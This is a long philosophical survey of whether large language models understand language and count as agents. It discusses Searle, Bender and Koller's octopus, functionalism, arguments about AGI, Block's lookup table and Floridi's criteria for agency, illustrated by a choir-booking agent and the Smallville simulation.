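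If they are right, the argument from training data to a lack of meaning fails. People blind from birth offer some support, because they learn a good deal about colours from talk alone, such as that purple is closer to blue than to yellow. But they also have touch, hearing and a life among other people, so most of their vocabulary is grounded in the ordinary way. Like Harnad's child with the zebra, they don't show that a whole language could be understood from words alone.

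Conceptual role theory also has the old problem that a network of relations might fit more than one set of things, as a street plan without names might fit two different towns. A richer network fits fewer sets, and language models learn extremely rich relations, but it is unclear whether relations alone could ever narrow the possibilities to one.

In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start instead from the historical view of reference, which explains how people today can refer to Napoleon. On this view, a speaker can use a word to refer to something without being able to recognise it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he had got the word from people who could tell them apart. A language model also got the word from people who used it for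 elms, and that may be enough for the model's word to refer to elms too.

Putnam's elm example weakens one part of the octopus story. Bender and Koller stress that O, the octopus, could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, but by that standard Putnam, who could not pick out an elm, did not understand "elm". O got the word "coconut" from people who used it for coconuts, so perhaps O's word refers to coconuts too.

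History alone can't make a word refer, though. A parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" also got the name from people who used it for Napoleon, but few would say that the parrot is talking about him. The usual theory adds that a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. If having that intention takes a mind, the question about reference leads back to the one Searle raised. Even a positive answer would have little practical value, because false claims about Napoleon must refer to him just as true ones do, and a model whose words refer to him can still get the date of Waterloo wrong.

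### Parrots, ELIZA and the evidence of fluency

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, where "stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities. The paper is mostly about the problems with building ever larger models, including the energy they use and the biases they absorb from the web. It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". This description adds little to the octopus argument. Floridi objects that models do more than repeat their training text, and a study of GPT-2 cited by Mahowald and colleagues gives him some support. It found that most of the model's sequences of five or more words were new.

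The more useful part of the argument explains why people would believe that a model understands even if it didn't. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist using a few simple rules. If the user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and asked what made the user think it hated them. Weizenbaum expected that nobody who had seen the rules would take ELIZA for more than a mechanism, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

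Bender thinks this happens because of how people normally interpret language. A reader works out what the writer must have been trying to convey, given what the two of them know, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words. To make sense of a text, the reader has to imagine a mind behind it. This works well when people write the texts, but readers still do this when a machine writes them.

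People's habit of imagining a mind behind the text they read is a good reason to discount the feeling that one is talking to somebody. But it isn't evidence that a model lacks understanding, since people would have the same feeling about a machine that did understand. The habit also can't explain successes that don't depend on a reader's interpretation. For example, whether a program written by a model works when a computer runs it doesn't depend on anyone imagining a mind behind the code.

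Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two abilities that readers tend to confuse. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" is followed by "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and a sense of what other people think.

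Their main evidence that language and thought can occur separately comes from the human brain. The areas that process language respond when people read or listen, but not when they do arithmetic, follow an argument in logic or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language through a stroke, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. The reverse also happens to some extent. People with semantic dementia can keep speaking while losing knowledge such as what colour pumpkins usually are.

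By 2024 language models had largely mastered the formal side of English. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, a model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%, against 89% for people. Models were less consistent on the functional side. They could produce sentences on the pattern of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, so are the semantics. Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring good thinking from good language, the mistake ELIZA's users made, and against inferring that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

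Fluent prose is therefore weak evidence that a model can think. The brain studies do not show that models can't think, because a network need not be organised like a brain. Mahowald and colleagues also deny that functional competence is impossible for models. They say that text contains so much knowledge that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of it. They observed the patchy results in models from 2024 or earlier, and developers were already working on the gaps with further training and added tools.

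### Training on images and on tasks with checkable results

Most leading models now learn from more than text. Developers train them on images paired with descriptions, and use reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result. For example, a model may write a program and receive a reward if the program passes its tests.

On Searle's view, adding images or rewards to the training makes no difference. An image reaches the network as numbers, which are just more symbols for the man in the Chinese room, and a reward only changes his rule book.

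Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form alone, so it matters a great deal whether a model is also rewarded for writing programs that pass tests. In their account, the meaning of a Java program is what it does with its inputs, and the reward gives the model information about that. A model that can run the program and read the output gets even more. This is like letting the octopus in their thought experiment build catapults and telling him each time whether the coconut flew. He might still misunderstand catapults, but not because he lacked the information.

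It is less clear how far this extends beyond code. Captioned photographs can connect "dog" with how dogs look, and a checked answer connects "prime number" with a fact about numbers, which Bender and Koller would also count as outside language. It is harder to see what could do this for "sorry". Human raters can indicate that they liked an apology, but a high rating doesn't show that the model understood what the apology was for.

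Bender and Koller also argue that children need other people to learn a language. In one study they cite, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television. Television combines words with pictures, so if machines had to learn as children do, adding pictures would not be enough, and they would need someone to interact with. But language models have learned grammar from text without interaction, so how children learn is a poor guide to what machines need.

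Bender maintains her position in her 2026 article, where she says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA but are still, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She mentions that workers rate the systems' outputs and that developers use the ratings in training, but she treats this as hidden human labour and not as a possible source of meaning. Given what she and Koller conceded in 2020, the claim about form needs a further argument for models trained this way. The ratings and images may well teach only a little meaning, but that is a claim about quantity, which thought experiments can't establish.

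Bender's alternative hypothesis about reasoning is that the system models how words are distributed, and the people testing it misread its output as reasoning. She says that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. It is fair to ask for such a theory, and researchers who study models' internals are trying to develop one. Some have found what look like internal models of the subject matter, which would be surprising if the systems modeled only the distribution of words. Her hypothesis would also need to explain why the answers that testers supposedly misread as reasoning so often match the result of running the code.

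Her objections are partly moral. Her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) lists comparing brains with computers as one way AI work dehumanises people. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to describe systems by what people build and use them to do, and to avoid flattering metaphors about cognition. Someone who believes that models have functional understanding could still follow most of this advice, because naming the task a program performs is usually clearer than saying that it "thinks".

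In September 2026 the magazine *Undark* published interviews with five experts, including Bender, on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, summarised them on his website in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (2026). According to Downes, Bender thinks people differ from machines in that they attach meaning to words. He objects that none of the experts explains how people do this, and suspects that they don't know. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same. Bender and Koller had made a start on an explanation in 2020, when they described how a toddler learns a word while she and a parent attend to the same object. But this describes the circumstances in which children learn words, and doesn't explain what attaching a meaning to a word involves. Without such an explanation, it is difficult to say what a machine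 would have to do to attach meaning to words.

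## The case that language models do understand

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, much as we define a mousetrap by what it does to mice, so they can say what a machine would have to do to understand. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this to AI: if a system's internal states play the same causal role as human beliefs, then they are beliefs, whether they occur in neurons or in computer chips. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion without functionalism, arguing that what the models do is good evidence of understanding, just as it would be in a person.

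### The right causal organisation

A thought experiment shows the appeal of functionalism. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips, each of which responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did. She goes on talking and behaving as before, because the chips have the same effects as the neurons they replaced. If she understood English before the operations but not afterwards, nobody could tell, and she would still insist that she understood. Searle's view allows for this strange result, since the chips might lack the causal powers of neurons.

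Unlike the woman's chips, a language model does not copy a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out what would have to be true for a computer to have a mind by simulating a brain. The relevant brain processes must be computable, real hardware must be able to run the computation, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation the mental states depend on. Meeting these conditions would show only that silicon could have a mind. Whether a language model has one depends on which causal roles a mind requires and whether anything in the model plays them.

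Functionalism has no consequences for a particular system until somebody specifies the role, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer, that describes how its mind works. The philosopher David Lewis started instead from commonplaces about people. Someone who sees rain usually comes to believe that it is raining, and someone who believes this and wants to stay dry usually takes an umbrella. Lewis's method replaces the words for mental states with variables:

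∃x ∃y (seeing rain tends to cause x, and x together with y tends to cause taking an umbrella)

The belief that it is raining is whatever state fills the place of x, and the desire to stay dry is whatever fills the place of y. A serious version would combine many commonplaces, because too many things fit a short one. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that on Lewis's version, language agents can more or less directly have beliefs and desires. These agents keep notes in plain English, which their developers designed to guide the agents' actions as beliefs and desires guide people's.

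Whether a system has beliefs, on a functionalist view, depends on how detailed the role of belief is. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that never feels it may have no beliefs. If belief requires only the ability to make simple assertions or to choose between behaviours according to context, a chess computer has beliefs too. Functionalism therefore removes the objection that machines are made of the wrong material to understand, but whether they do understand still depends on how the role is defined.

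### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, proposes judging machines by the standards we use for people. It argues that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, that no single test is decisive, and that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). It concludes that current language models have general intelligence, meaning that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.

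This is an inference to the best explanation. If a woman answers questions about French history all evening, the best explanation is that she knows some French history. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use:

| Tier | What it takes | Did models meet it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
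| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

For the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues do not require the third tier, since hardly any people reach it. They also think perfection is too much to ask, because we call people intelligent despite their false memories and biases.

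Floridi could accept nearly all of this, because he uses "intelligence" to mean understanding, while Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. They disagree more directly about the objections that Chen and colleagues try to answer.

One objection is that the models are parrots. In Johnson's description, critics think that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The expert tier already counts against that prediction, because olympiad organisers set new problems every year. But this evidence doesn't show what the models are doing instead. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

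Critics also say that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged or work. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage quoted by a Daily Nous reader, that a system has a world model if it can answer "what if" questions correctly. By that standard, a chatbot that can work out how a car battery would behave after a night indoors has a world model of the battery. This will satisfy people who equate understanding with giving the right answers. Someone who thinks that understanding requires the right internal representation will object that Chen and colleagues have described the use of a world model instead of explaining what one is.

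Chen and colleagues answer the objection that the models have no bodies by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example, because he grew up with a working body and his case shows only that a person can keep his intelligence after losing most movement. The alien is a better one, although we would probably assume that it had evolved somewhere and interacted with its surroundings. Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, noticed that the reply fits badly with the definition of general intelligence. If general intelligence means doing almost everything cognitive that people do, and controlling a body is partly cognitive, then counting bodily control isn't a human-centred bias.

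### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, draw a much bigger conclusion from much more ordinary evidence. They begin with the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that the capital is Paris. They then add a series of links:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
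- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
- Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and an intention involves a goal.
- Anything that chooses its actions to suit its goals, and its answers to suit the questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans. They do not address whether it is conscious, partly because they think the question is too hard.

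Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding, and they insist that they are not functionalists. Functionalists believe that having a mind is just having the right organisation, so a single mindless system with that organisation would refute their theory. Evidence can be good even if it could mislead. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could conceivably be in the same position. Cappelen and Dever think the Chinese room and the octopus likewise show at most that the evidence could mislead. A sceptic has to name a feature that people have and language models lack, and then show that understanding depends on it.

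Cappelen and Dever also reply to someone who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. Teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know, and Cappelen and Dever think that Claude's correct answers would be an unexplained fluke if it had no knowledge. This goes too far, because a calculator has no knowledge and its correct answers are not a fluke.

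The argument therefore depends mostly on its opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We hardly ever attribute beliefs to a pavement or fail to attribute them to a neighbour, and they put our reliability well above 99%. They say that even ELIZA, the chatbot from 1966, fooled people only briefly.

This record comes almost entirely from easy cases. A fluent conversation is weaker evidence of a mind the more often mindless systems can produce one. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that a system has a mind, and assume that any system with a mind would converse fluently. If only one mindless system in a thousand could do so, a fluent conversation raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.001), or about 0.999. If nine in ten could do so after training on an enormous amount of human writing, the probability rises only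 to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. We can't learn which of these rates applies to language models from people's success with pavements and neighbours.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in a comment on Daily Nous. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people have spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit. He argues that how a system came about is part of the evidence, so treating a computer's answers differently from a person's isn't bias. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that there are human-centred assumptions both in people's judgments about chatbots and in the traditional theories that Cappelen and Dever want to revise.

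### When the mechanism is already known

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how the human mind works, and we have no rival explanation for its behaviour. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, and he thinks this already explains what the models do without any appeal to understanding. To establish that a model has general intelligence, somebody would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

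Grzankowski and colleagues had examined arguments of this kind a year earlier. They call them etiological, because they appeal to how a model came about or how it produces its output. Such an explanation makes understanding superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that the model understands, and is better. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist might explain why a man said "Madrid" by tracing signals from his ears to his tongue, but the man would still have known the capital of Spain. Cappelen and Dever make the same objection to the remark that ChatGPT is just autocomplete, noting that a hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton fibres but is also worth a hundred dollars.

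Token prediction also explains little, because it fits every output a model could produce, including the wrong ones. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with the Sally–Anne task, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. A model that answers correctly because it can work out what people believe should also do well on quite different stories about mistaken beliefs, while one that has matched a familiar pattern should fail when someone changes the details. Both models would be predicting tokens, so Vannacci's explanation gives no reason to prefer the account without understanding.

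Grzankowski and colleagues think the argument does work in one important case. If a model writes that it is in pain, its training on people's descriptions of pain plausibly explains the statement completely, and that explanation competes with the idea that the model feels anything. A correct answer to a new problem is harder to explain this way. A model can copy the words "it hurts" from other texts, but if no text contains the answer, the model needs some procedure for finding it.

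Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI with stage magic. The magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so however good they get, they will only ever simulate magic. Feser says that computers can likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. The comparison works if understanding, like magic, cannot be produced by ordinary physical means. But many things can be. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, notes that only people and some animals lifted things before machines, yet nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts. To use the comparison against AI, Feser would first have to show that understanding is more like magic than like lifting.

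Grzankowski and colleagues end up with modest inflationism, a much weaker position than Cappelen and Dever's. On this view, we may cautiously attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models if we use those words in an undemanding sense. For example, a model has a belief in this sense if one of its internal states represents something as being so and has the usual effects of a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Lin denies that the models have unified beliefs or intentions, but also allows such words for carefully specified functional roles. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a state that meets only the undemanding standard should be called a belief.

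### What the failures count against

If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on anyone else's, her tutor will suspect that she memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call similar reasoning about language models the robustness strategy: if a model fails on tasks that an ability should cover, we should be less confident that it has the ability. They accept this in principle but warn against drawing conclusions from a few failures.

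Some failures have little to do with understanding. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. Other failures resemble human slips. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the way people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", without noticing that it should be Noah. The comparison is reasonable, although they admit that people may be less likely to make the mistake with the riddle.

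In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that the models' successes are misleading. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. Developers train models on similar material, and the models can then do worse when conditions change only modestly. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason about anything else.

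Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input flagged the uncertainty. This difference in judgment is real and matters to anyone who relies on the ratings. It is weaker evidence that the models lack understanding, because people can be overconfident about things they understand well.

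The rest of their case is uneven. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity growth depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also play down the models' mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems, but AI has since settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

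### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies. Its makers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, written as Block's aunt Bertha might have replied. After each message, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass a conversation test of that length, but hardly anyone would say that it understands what it is saying, and any intelligence in its replies came from the people who wrote them.

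Block's machine is a serious problem for any definition of intelligence based only on performance, including the one Chen and colleagues start from. Feser compares such definitions to defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would make pyrite count as gold. The machine is less of a problem for functionalists, who can say that nothing in its lookup table plays the role of a belief or a line of reasoning.

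But the table is too large to explain how real language models work. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates its size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the table needs 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those word strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

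*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses this difference to define a score. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂m / (m × b). A times table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries of 8 bits and scores about 0.006. A times table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries of 14 bits and scores about 0.0001, and Block's table scores practically zero. A short multiplication program would score far higher, because it can cover more problems without getting bigger. But the score does not obviously measure understanding, since a pocket calculator contains such a program.

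*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a times table ending at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite studies showing that models can memorise only a limited amount and that they also produce text that is not in their training material. The models must be using regularities of some kind to generate this new text.

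Those regularities could still be shallow. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks models interpolate, meaning they do well on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. The size of Block's table doesn't count against this view, because interpolation takes far less memory than a complete table.

Maudlin thinks the size of Block's table doesn't matter. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, it is an open question how big the system has to be, and language models prove that it can be much smaller than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but intelligence can still be the best explanation for the behaviour. A model that fits on a hard drive is too small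 to hold a complete table of answers, so such a table can't explain what it does.

### Views that no evidence could change

Each side accuses the other of holding a view that no evidence could change. Believers say that sceptics set a harder test whenever a model passes the last one. Feser says that more data and better algorithms will only produce "a more convincing simulation", and a reader of his blog asked whether there was anything specific that computers could never do because they lack intelligence. Vannacci sets a test, but no computer could pass it, because a computer's mechanism fully accounts for everything it does. People would also fail the test if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

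Feser can answer that his claim was never about behaviour. On his view, better performance is no more evidence that a model understands than better tricks are evidence that Penn and Teller are wizards. This is consistent, but it gives us no reason to expect a model to fail at anything, so someone who accepts his claim could still trust a model with a difficult proof.

Sceptics say that believers have redefined intelligence. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and people now use it for high benchmark scores or for doing economically useful work. This is a fair criticism of some recent usage. But since the 1950s AI researchers have described machine intelligence as the ability to solve the problems that people solve, so Chen and colleagues did not invent their standard. *Turing cycles*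 (2026) suggests that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, and that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise reject a single scale, because AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others.

The believers' more serious problem is how they treat mistakes. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer that a system lacks a mind because it performs poorly, since children talk nonsense and still have minds. But we have plenty of other evidence that children have minds. If every success counts as evidence of understanding and every failure is excused as a mistake people also make, no test result could count against understanding. Floridi makes the reverse error by counting failures as evidence against understanding and explaining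 away successes.

Both sides can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect. Masley thinks that most people who say AI can't really think also expect it to do badly at reasoning through unfamiliar cases, which could turn out to be wrong. Believers can also make a prediction that could fail. If a model that did well on published arithmetic tests scored no better than chance on a new examiner's questions, and nobody could find another cause, believers should conclude what the tutor concluded about her student.

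## Whether language models are agents, and whether agency needs intelligence

Floridi claims that language models are agents and that they lack intelligence. The arguments about understanding concern only the second claim. Several philosophers doubt the first, including some who agree with him that the models write without understanding. Others think some AI systems have beliefs and desires, which is more than Floridi's notion of agency requires. The systems have also changed since he wrote. In March 2023 ChatGPT answered a message and waited for the next one, whereas developers now offer systems that work on a task for hours.

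### A choir trip, booked three ways

Suppose the secretary of a choir in Leeds has to get 40 singers to Lisbon in May for less than £12,000. She could ask one question of a model that has no memory and no tools. The model suggests some flights and hotels, and stops. It meets one of Floridi's three criteria, interactivity, because it responds to her question. It doesn't seem autonomous, because it did nothing until she asked. It isn't adaptable either, because answering her doesn't change it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare such a model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and notes to himself.

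She could instead use a chatbot that saves notes about her. In January she mentions that one of the altos uses a wheelchair, and in March the chatbot suggests only hotels with lifts. As far as she can see, its rule for picking hotels has changed, so it is adaptable, but it still acts only when she writes to it.

Or she could give the task and the choir's bank card to a system that plans and uses tools, and go to bed. The system searches for flights and finds that the airline accepts at most nine passengers per booking. It records this limit, splits the choir into groups and has booked everything by morning. It has responded to the airline's website, worked all night without a message from her and changed how it books, so it meets all three criteria.

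| System, as the secretary sees it | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering one question | yes | no | no |
| Chatbot with memory | yes | no | yes |
| System that plans and uses tools | yes | yes | yes |

An engineer who looks only at the network would instead put "yes, no, no" in every row of the table, and at this level none of the systems would be an agent. All three could use the same network, with the same parameters, and differ only in whether the surrounding program saves notes or prompts the network for each new step.

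Even the first "no" for autonomy is open to question. If we watch the model token by token, it adds several hundred tokens after the question without any new stimulus. Floridi counts a pendulum as autonomous even though it needs a push to start.

Floridi expects judgments about agency to vary with the level of abstraction, and he asks only that the level be suitable. The secretary's level suits the booking system because she needs to know what it might do with the card. In 2023, ChatGPT's adaptability was visible mainly to someone who watched OpenAI retrain it. So his claim that language models are agents fits the booking system better than the chatbot he was writing about.

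Dung scores systems on five dimensions of agency instead of giving a single verdict. On his account, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it runs only when someone prompts it. A language model without extensions also lacks efficacy, the ability to affect the world directly, because a person has to act on the text it produces. But it has goals in a weak sense, because we can predict its behavior by assuming it aims to predict text accurately. A pocket calculator doesn't have goals even in this sense, because there is no state it keeps seeking.

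The booking system would score higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning. Its score for acting for reasons is harder to determine. Dung thinks that to act for reasons, it is enough to have beliefs and be able to examine one's reasons and endorse or revise them. The system may write that it chose separate tickets because the group fare was non-refundable, but this doesn't establish that the fare rules led to the choice.

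### Who books the flights?

Van Lier grants that a model can generate text without understanding it, but she objects to Floridi's thesis. She argues that getting a meaningful text from ChatGPT takes understanding, because someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. She concludes that the text comes from a collaborative agent made up of the model and its user, with the user in charge. This agent includes a thinking person, so in her view nobody has yet separated agency from intelligence.

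That was a fair description of how people used ChatGPT in 2023. It fits the choir's trip less well, because the secretary gave one instruction and went to bed. She may check the bookings in the morning, but people who hire a travel agent also give short instructions and check the result, and we don't say they helped book the flights. Van Lier's objection gets weaker as systems need less supervision.

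She also complains that Floridi and Sanders's definition makes an earthquake an agent, which the three criteria are meant to prevent. She proposes instead that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, for example, but when it eats and where it looks for food are up to it. Van Lier adds the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that we can roughly predict what people will do because they have a settled style, although they can always depart from it.

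A language model's output is also partly predictable, since the program draws each token at random from learned probabilities. Van Lier doesn't decide whether this is enough. She asks, among other things, whether a model can choose not to respond. Models do refuse requests, but a refusal is also a response. The random draw does little to show that a model chooses what it writes. If the secretary rolled a die to choose among six hotels, it would be up to her whether to roll it, but not which number came up.

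### The tentacle and the bacterium

Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacle meets Floridi's criteria for agency, but thinks it would be a mistake to call it an agent. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle can tell food from other objects by touch and chemical signals. It can move without instructions from the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the tentacle itself determines where to bend. It also seems to store patterns of movement acquired through use.

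He says that a severed tentacle lacks functional unity, meaning that it can't both generate goals and pursue them. If it took hold of a piece of crab and curled up, we couldn't tell whether it was fetching the crab, inspecting it or just twitching. The same movement in a live octopus counts as fetching, because it brings food to the mouth of an animal that wants to eat. Similarly, he says, the software in a self-driving car is driving only because a passenger wants to go somewhere. He prefers to call AI systems scaffolds, meaning parts of the environment that people build to help them think and act, although these scaffolds respond to what people do.

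The evidence that a tentacle is adaptable is fairly weak, since researchers only infer that it acquired its movements through use, and the octopus stores what it learns about objects in its brain. Floridi could also accept that a tentacle is an agent. That would be no stranger than counting Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, as an agent, which he already has to do at a suitable level of abstraction.

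The comparison with the severed tentacle also works better for some AI systems than for others. Someone who had never heard of the choir could read the booking system's log and see that its actions were aimed at getting 40 people to Lisbon. Its behaviour is recognisably purposeful, even though it did not set the goal itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros explain where such a goal could come from, using three conditions for autonomous agency. Their model is a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

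- **Individuality:** The bacterium's metabolism produces its parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** Because it would fall apart without food, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** It regulates its own exchange with its surroundings, for example by swimming towards the sugar. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement is good for the patient, but the nurse is the one who acts.

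They argue that ChatGPT does not meet these conditions. People maintain it, and its developers decide what counts as an error. It mostly reacts to prompts, although they concede that planning and tools can partly overcome this. They also say that a model notices its own mistakes only when someone prompts it to look. That is less true of reasoning models, which developers train to check their steps, but the developers still decide what counts as a good step.

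Suppose a company gave a booking system its own bank account and set it to shut down if it earned too little to pay for its servers. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably deny that money would then be good for the system in the way sugar is good for the bacterium, because the system still wouldn't produce its own parts. They would presumably also object that the company chose the condition, but a bacterium didn't choose to need sugar either.

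In any case, the arrangement wouldn't make the system better at finding hotels. Agency of this biological kind has little to do with competence.

Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's claim, and think language models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency". The intelligence they mean comes from the people who wrote the training text, and they compare ChatGPT to a library that talks. But they count a bacterium as an agent, and few people would call a bacterium intelligent. So they agree with Floridi that agency can exist without intelligence, and deny only that language models are an example.

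### Judging by behaviour and by what is inside

Philosophers of action usually ask which of a person's movements are actions. Raising a hand to greet someone is an action, but if a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand go up, the movement just happens to the person. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), points out that this question assumes the person can act at all. With a machine, we first have to establish that it can act. Wong finds that AI researchers tend to take this for granted, though they are more careful about claiming that machines are intelligent.

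One way to find out whether a language model is an agent is to watch what it does, as a biologist might watch an unfamiliar animal. But people see agency too easily. In a 1944 experiment, they saw it even in moving geometric shapes. Another way is to study things that certainly can act, work out what enables them to, and look for it in the machine. This may wrongly exclude a machine because it is built unlike an animal. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence. If a system behaved just like an agent but nothing inside it could plausibly support agency, we would take back the claim that it was one.

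*AI Wellbeing*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, considers theories of both kinds. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated village from 2023 whose residents were programs built around a language model. Each resident kept a file of observations in English. The model rated the observations for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in the village, asked what they would like to do at the party and included their suggestions in its plans.

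Whether this resident wanted to hold a party depends on what a desire is:

| Theory | What beliefs and desires require | Do the residents have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to behave and think in certain ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | Internal representations that have content and affect behaviour | Yes |
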